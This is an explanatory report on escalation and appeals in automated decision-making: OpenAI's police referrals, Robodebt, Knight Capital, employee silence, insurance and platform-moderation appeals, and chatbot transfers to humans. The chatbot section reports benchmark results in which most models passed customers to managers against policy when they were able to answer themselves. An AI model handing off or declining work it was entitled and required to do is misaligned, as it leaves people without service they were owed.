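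Geist's argument is stronger against a legal duty to report flags than against reporting the Tumbler Ridge account. The 100,000 false flags in the example are a reason not to send raw flags to the police, but they have little bearing on a case that has already passed several reviews. About one in 15 of the cases that reach the senior investigators is real, and if the Journal's report is right, some of OpenAI's own staff thought the Tumbler Ridge account was serious enough to report.

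Eby wants a national threshold for when companies must report troubling behaviour to the police. He told reporters that companies can't be trusted to set their own, particularly when they face no consequences for failing to meet it. Private companies currently set their own because Canada's privacy law doesn't require them to make these reports. Geist would first require them to publish their escalation standards and the number of reports they make each year. If those standards proved too strict, the government could then set uniform ones. A government would need the figures Geist wants published to choose a sensible national threshold, so the two proposals are more compatible than they first appear.

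OpenAI reported making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 and says they are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that it didn't give the number of users or conversations behind that total, a figure for an earlier quarter, or the number of referrals that led to arrests or charges. The total alone doesn't show whether the process is careful or mostly refers harmless people to the police.

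The company's other published counts don't fill the gap. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, but governments made those requests to OpenAI. A safety report promised for early 2027 will cover the second half of 2026. To help readers judge the threshold, it would need to give the number of cases at each stage, as in the table above, and what the police later found. It should also count users who attacked someone after OpenAI decided not to report them.

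### Robodebt

A single grave case can force a decision within hours, but evidence that a whole system is wrong usually emerges bit by bit, and managers can deal with each bit without stopping the system. This happened for more than four years in Australia's Robodebt scheme. A Royal Commission, which is a public inquiry with strong legal powers, examined the scheme in its 2023 report.

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used software to compare the income welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. Where the software lacked details, it spread the yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 between July, when the tax year begins, and December, then lost her job and received benefits from January to June. Averaging gave her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. The system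 could then calculate that she owed money, and she had to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

The Commission found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way didn't fit the law. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, went ahead with the plan, and ministers approved it on the understanding that no change to the law was needed.

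More warnings came in 2017. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the debts, wrote to the head of her department with detailed concerns about how it was treating people. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, decided in several cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal. It dealt with those cases but kept using averaging on everyone else.

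In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, gave the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that the law didn't support averaging. The department never had the opinion finalised. The government didn't stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, had reached a similar conclusion. A Federal Court judge later put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

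A front-line officer, a tribunal member and two sets of lawyers gave warnings, some of which reached very senior people. But those people had promised savings from the scheme, and they could leave a warning unanswered without recording why. If the department had been required either to accept the draft opinion or to explain in writing within 30 days why it was wrong, it could not simply have left it as a draft. The answer also needed to go to somebody outside both departments, such as the Solicitor-General, who ended the argument quickly once the government asked.

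Losing a case should also have had wider consequences. When a tribunal finds a fault in the method rather than in one person's file, an organisation should find every other decision made by the same method and stop making new ones until it has changed the method or won an appeal.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had far less time to act than Robodebt's managers, who had years. It had about an hour and a half before its system began to lose money, and then lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described the failure in an October 2013 order.

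In late July 2012 Knight installed new trading software on its eight servers, but a technician missed one and no second person checked the work. The missed server still had old code that the firm no longer used. The new software reused a signal that had once switched that code on. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the signal reached the missed server, and the old code kept sending out more orders without registering that it had already filled the originals. It made more than four million trades.

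Between about 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, Knight's computers sent 97 emails to a group of staff, each mentioning an error in the old code. According to the SEC, Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The emails had no named recipient and no deadline, and nothing happened when nobody replied.

Staff also made things worse once they knew something was wrong. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly, which caused the old code to run on those servers as well. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff when a serious problem developed. Staff tried to find and repair the fault while the system kept trading and losing an average of about $10 million a minute.

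Knight had a smaller warning in October 2011, when it lost about $7.5 million after a system used test data for real trading. The SEC criticised the firm for fixing that problem without asking more broadly whether its controls could stop large numbers of mistaken orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, much less than its later trading loss.

### Stop authority

At Knight, somebody needed the right to halt trading before anyone understood the cause of the fault. People tend to delay such a decision because a stop is visible and expensive, and may turn out to be wrong. But they don't need to be certain. If a pause costs a firm $100,000 a minute in lost business and a real fault costs $10 million a minute, the firm should stop when it thinks the chance of a real fault is more than 1%.

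The same reasoning gives a different answer for the boilers. Suppose the insurer's system also settles 240 boiler claims a week without a referral. If the fault is real and the system gets a fifth of these wrong, the errors cost $9,600 a week. Having people decide all the claims would cost $4,800, so suspending the system saves $4,800 if the reviewers make no mistakes. If there is no fault and the system gets only 2% wrong, the errors cost about $960, and suspending it wastes about $3,840. The insurer should therefore suspend the system for these claims if it thinks the chance of a real fault is above about 44%. Unlike Knight, it has time to check 50 of the claims first, which would take one reviewer about a day.

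The person on duty should therefore have the authority to stop a system when losses grow by the minute, but a more senior owner can keep that authority when losses grow by the week. A junior employee who can stop a system doesn't need the right to restart it. The insurer could let any team leader suspend automatic decisions on one type of claim for a day, and require the head of risk to approve a restart. Team leaders who stop the system in good faith shouldn't be penalized if they turn out to be wrong, because a penalty would make others hesitate to stop it.

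The organisation has to decide in advance what happens when it stops an automated system. Suspending automated decisions on boiler claims sends 240 more claims a week to reviewers, which is manageable. Suspending the whole system would send them 10,000 a day, and the 34 reviewers can handle only about 2,000. The insurer would then need to pay the smallest claims automatically or tell customers to wait. A stop should also be a single action that staff have practised, rather than a repair that can fail, such as Knight's removal of recent software.

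### Why staff keep bad news to themselves

A route to senior management helps only if staff use it. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Many feared being seen as troublemakers or damaging a relationship, and about a quarter thought speaking up would make no difference. The sample was small, but these reasons would make sense to anyone who had watched a department ignore a warning like Taylor's.

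People are reluctant to pass on bad news even when they didn't cause it, as Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser found in experiments published in 1970. The effect compounds with each layer of management. If three managers in a chain each pass on 80% of the serious warnings they receive, only about half reach senior management.

James Detert and Amy Edmondson, in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), describe unspoken rules that employees follow without being taught them. One is never to go over the boss's head, so a formal route around a manager who refuses may go unused for years. Another is to raise a problem only with solid data or a solution in hand, and a reviewer who has seen one strange boiler claim has neither.

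An organisation can escalate disagreements automatically so that staff don't need the courage to go over a manager's head. For example, if a handler recommends calling the police and the manager refuses, the software could send both opinions to the head of legal. Software can also count overrides, so that no single reviewer has to claim that the system is broken. Automatic escalation adds to the work of senior staff, so it makes sense only for the most serious disagreements.

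Training people to speak up has worked less well than one might expect. In a randomised trial reported by Daniel Raemer and colleagues in 2016, anaesthetists took part in a simulated operation where a colleague made questionable decisions. Those who had first attended a workshop on speaking up challenged their colleagues no more effectively than those who hadn't.

Managers' behaviour seems to matter more. In a 2007 study of a restaurant chain, Detert and Ethan Burris found that staff offered more suggestions for improvement when they saw their managers as open to ideas and willing to act on them. This is a correlation, and managers may also be more open with staff who make good suggestions. But an insurer can easily act on it by telling every reviewer who reports a problem what happened next, including when the answer was no.

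Staff who take a concern outside the company run a much greater risk. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how large corporate frauds in the United States came to light. Of the employees they could identify as whistleblowers, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Employees exposed a larger share of frauds in healthcare, where US law often lets them keep part of the money the government recovers. Staff who dispute a threshold rather than report fraud have the same fear of losing their jobs. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that recent firings at OpenAI show the danger of leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, and so knows the subject but also has a stake in the argument.

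If any of these measures work, the number of reported problems should rise. In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Edmondson found that units with more open leaders recorded higher rates of medication errors, probably because nurses there were more willing to report mistakes. If reports double after the insurer opens a new route to the head of risk, a director could easily conclude that the system has become worse. The random checks of the system's decisions can show whether it has, because they don't depend on anyone's willingness to complain.

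## Complaints and appeals from the people affected

A customer can also trigger a referral by objecting to a decision, even if the system's confidence was high and no staff member noticed anything wrong. In an appeal, the customer asks someone who has the right to change the decision to review it. Some laws give people the right to appeal.

### Where people drop out

Before a customer can appeal, the insurer has to tell them that it has refused their claim, and why. The customer needs a way to object and send evidence. Someone other than the original decision-maker then has to decide the claim afresh. If a mistake found on appeal could have affected other customers, the insurer should find their claims and correct those too.

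Suppose the insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 claims in a month. These invented figures show how few of those customers might get their money:

| Step | Customers left | Why the others drop out |
|---|---|---|
| The customer reads the refusal | 900 | The letter went to an old address |
| The customer sees that it is wrong | 500 | The letter says only "not covered" |
| The customer appeals | 150 | The form is long, or the claim is small |
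| A person with the right to overturn it reads the appeal | 120 | The appeal goes back to the same system |
| The customer wins | 100 | A document is missing |

Better reviewers can't help much here, because only 150 customers appeal. If clearer letters helped 800 customers see the mistake instead of 500, and the later steps worked as before, 160 would win. When a letter gives a specific reason, such as "the plumber's report describes a slow leak", the customer can answer it, for example by pointing out that the report is about a different pipe. Since 1 January 2026, US health insurers have had to give specific reasons when they deny prior authorisation, California Insider reports.

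In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals, according to RTÉ. Meta, which owns both, has promised to change this, and the Commission announced on 30 November 2026 that the promises are now binding (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to carry them out.

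Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that Meta will give users a text box and let them attach up to three files. Martha Dimitratou, who runs a group that monitors online censorship, told her that Meta should also explain who will check this evidence and how much of that work will be automated. A model that receives the same information twice will probably give the same answer.

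### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans within Medicare, the US government's insurance programme for older and disabled people. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the most recent complete figures.

| Stage in 2024 | Number | Share |
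|---|---|---|
| Requests for prior authorisation | 52.8 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Appealed | About 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
| Overturned in full or in part | About 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |

These denials include decisions by both people and software, and the data don't separate the two. Few companies in the NAIC's health survey reported using AI for denials. The figures are therefore evidence about appeals in general and can't show how often AI is wrong.

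KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has newer but less complete data. In 2025 the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests and overturned 67% of the denials that patients or doctors appealed. Insurers didn't have to publish the number of appeals. The fall from 80.7% to 67% may not reflect any real change, because the newer figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests.

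Insurers overturned a smaller share of appealed denials in two other kinds of plan, 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. One possible reason is that Medicare Advantage insurers must send a case to an independent reviewer if they uphold the denial. According to KFF, the US health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to review the first appeal more carefully. Any organisation could adopt the same rule, so that customers who lose an appeal don't have to start another one.

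### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so appealed decisions are wrong more often than other decisions. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. If 40 of those 100 customers and 10 of the other 900 appeal, a perfect reviewer would overturn 40 of the 50 appealed refusals, or 80%, although only 10% of all the refusals were wrong.

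The Medicare Advantage figures are consistent with anywhere from 9% to 98% of denials being wrong, even if every appeal was decided correctly. The share would be 9% if all the unappealed denials were right and 98% if they were all wrong. Some of the overturned denials may also have been reasonable when the insurer made them because, as KFF notes, the original request may have lacked the necessary documents.

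An insurer can narrow this range by checking a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. If 10% of the unappealed Medicare Advantage denials were wrong, about 18% of all Medicare Advantage denials would be wrong.

A low appeal rate doesn't show that people are satisfied. Someone whose $150 claim has been refused might need three hours to appeal and have an even chance of winning. Her expected gain is $75 for three hours' work, so she may give up even if she is sure the insurer is wrong. Seriously ill people have less energy for paperwork, and some patients may have paid for the treatment themselves or gone without it.

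Appeal rates also differ between insurers, from 1.6% of denials at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan to 19.9% at CVS Health. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, who may settle more disagreements informally. But Kaiser overturned 51% of the denials that people appealed, so many of those patients had good reason to object.

### Appeals against content moderation

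The EU's Digital Services Act gives social media users the right to complain to the platform about a moderation decision, such as the removal of a post, and to take the dispute to a certified outside body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them.

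In the blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up figures from large platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms had reversed their decisions, in full or in part, in response to 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. Maynard calls this rate the "closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate", but a comparison of TikTok and YouTube shows how misleading it can be. The table combines Maynard's figures with data that Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) analysed in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*.

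| | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints decided | 15.4 million | 7.0 million |
| Share of complaints reversed | 46.2% | 9.6% |
| Moderation actions on the platform's own initiative | 258.7 million | 30.0 million, without advertisements |
| Reversals divided by those actions | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Share of flagged content that automated systems flagged wrongly, by the platform's own estimate | 2.4% | 13.7% |

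TikTok reverses its decisions in nearly five times as large a share of complaints as YouTube does, but YouTube's automated systems are wrong far more often by the platforms' own estimates. YouTube may receive more complaints that have no chance of success. According to Maynard, it suspended about 1.5 million users or accounts for making complaints it considered manifestly unfounded.

These figures are all imprecise. Some complaints concern posts that a platform left up, and Trujillo and colleagues found large inconsistencies in the data. TikTok, for example, recorded only 169.2 million of its actions in the EU's public database. Auditors have also found problems with the complaint systems, and KPMG lists complaint handling among the DSA duties that drew the most negative audit opinions.

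Very few users take a dispute to an outside body. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the same six months, about one for every 1,800 complaints that platforms had rejected. Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision, but many of these losses may have been defaults, where the platform didn't send the material needed for a review.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) separates default decisions from those made after reviewing the content. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and decided more than 10,200. In 72% of its decisions, the platform had sent no content, so the user won by default. Where the centre could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time. The mix of cases affects this figure, since more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,900 reviewed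 cases came from three organisations that collect examples of hate speech.

Defaults were most common when users wanted a suspended account back. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes of this kind but could review fewer than 150, and it overturned about a third of those suspensions.

A win doesn't guarantee a remedy, because these decisions don't bind the platforms. A user can spend weeks on a dispute, win by default and still not get their account back if the platform ignores the result. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues give figures from User Rights, a German dispute body where two of them work. The final outcome matched the body's decision in nearly 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of those involving Meta's platforms.

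### Asking a chatbot for a person

A customer who wants to appeal may first have to go through a chatbot. The software has to recognise the request, which is easy if she types "let me speak to a person" and harder if she writes "I've told you this three times". It then has to choose a queue and pass on the conversation so that she doesn't have to repeat herself. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) also recommends telling the customer why she is being transferred. She still has no appeal if the chatbot sends her to a clerk who can only repeat the refusal.

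Companies need a strict definition of a transfer to count failures. One test in *SCOPE* (2026) accepts a live connection, a support ticket for a human specialist or a promise that a person will make contact. A phone number or a link to a general help page doesn't count, because the customer has to start again. Companies should count a promised call as a success only after somebody has made it.

The best evidence on what happens after a transfer comes from a randomised experiment at the Chinese online shopping company Alibaba in August 2024. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer service workers, some of whom supervised an AI agent that handled standard problems. They compared the agent's 11,069 chats with similar chats that people had handled from the start.

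| What happened in the chat | Share of AI chats | Length | Customers who came back within a week about the same problem | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software found a problem the AI couldn't solve and called a person | 44.1% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected frustration or doubt and called a person | 8.6% | 41% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
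| The supervisor stepped in first | 12.3% | 10% longer | Down 3 points, though this could be chance | Down 0.52 |
| The AI finished alone | 35.0% | 65% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

Transfers from the AI to a human worker went well when the AI had reached the limit of its abilities, and badly when they happened only after the customer became frustrated. Workers who took over chats with frustrated customers replied more slowly and sent fewer messages. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw little chance of rescuing the conversation. But customers who lose patience with an AI may be harder to please anyway, and matching similar chats can't fully remove that difference.

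The experiment offers little evidence about customers who ask for a person and never reach one, because every chat had a human supervisor. A company can miss these customers if it counts every chat that ends without a transfer as a success. They also may not return to complain. In a survey by the consultancy Gartner (2026), only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

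Chatbots can also transfer too many people. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested 20 models with simulated customers. Where a transfer was possible, the models transferred 3.8% of conversations with a neutral customer and 31.2% of conversations with a customer who kept talking after the decision. Of those 179 transfers, 152 were wrong. In one case the policy required the chatbot to answer a question and close the case, but 17 of the 20 models sent it to a manager. A company could let customers choose to talk to a person at any time and still train the chatbot not to transfer questions it can answer.

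### Who should do the work

Appeals make the people harmed by a mistake do the work of correcting it. This can waste time overall, even if it saves the organisation money. If one in ten of an insurer's refusals is wrong and a review takes eight minutes, reviewing every refusal would take staff 80 minutes for each wrong one. A customer might spend three hours on an appeal. The insurer also keeps the money whenever a wrongly refused customer gives up, so it has little financial reason to make appeals easier.

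Customers know things the organisation doesn't. A reviewer can read a file perfectly and still not know that a plumber inspected the wrong pipe. There is some evidence for this from User Rights, which sends the user's explanation to the platform at the start of a dispute. According to Eder and colleagues, platforms then reversed their decisions without a ruling in 35.8% of completed cases, although the share ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. Some platforms may have just wanted to end the dispute, so new facts may not explain all of these reversals.

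This reply justifies asking customers for facts, but not waiting for an appeal before asking. The insurer could ask "When did you first notice the leak?" before it refuses the claim, which might take the customer five minutes. It should also look for errors its own staff can find. Appeals would then mostly be about disagreements and facts nobody thought to ask for. Other people can also do some of the work of appealing, as doctors do for their patients.

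### Correcting similar cases

A successful appeal normally helps one person, even if the same fault has affected hundreds, as in the Robodebt tribunal cases.

Evidence from the outside dispute bodies is also discouraging. In March 2026 a media charity challenged an AI-altered TikTok video of a newsreader's report on the war in Ukraine. Appeals Centre Europe decided that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April, and the charity had noticed many similar ones. The centre rules only on the disputes it receives and makes no general policy recommendations. Eder and colleagues argue that platforms could use such rulings to adjust their automated systems, but they don't measure how often platforms do this.

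An insurer could search for similar cases after every successful appeal. Suppose an appeal shows that the system confuses "slow drain" with "slow leak", and a search finds 300 other refusals that mention a slow drain. The insurer checks 30 at random and finds that 12 are wrong, so about 120 of the 300 are probably wrong. Reviewing all 300 would cost $6,000 and correct errors worth about $24,000. The insurer should then pay the wrongly refused customers without waiting for them to appeal.
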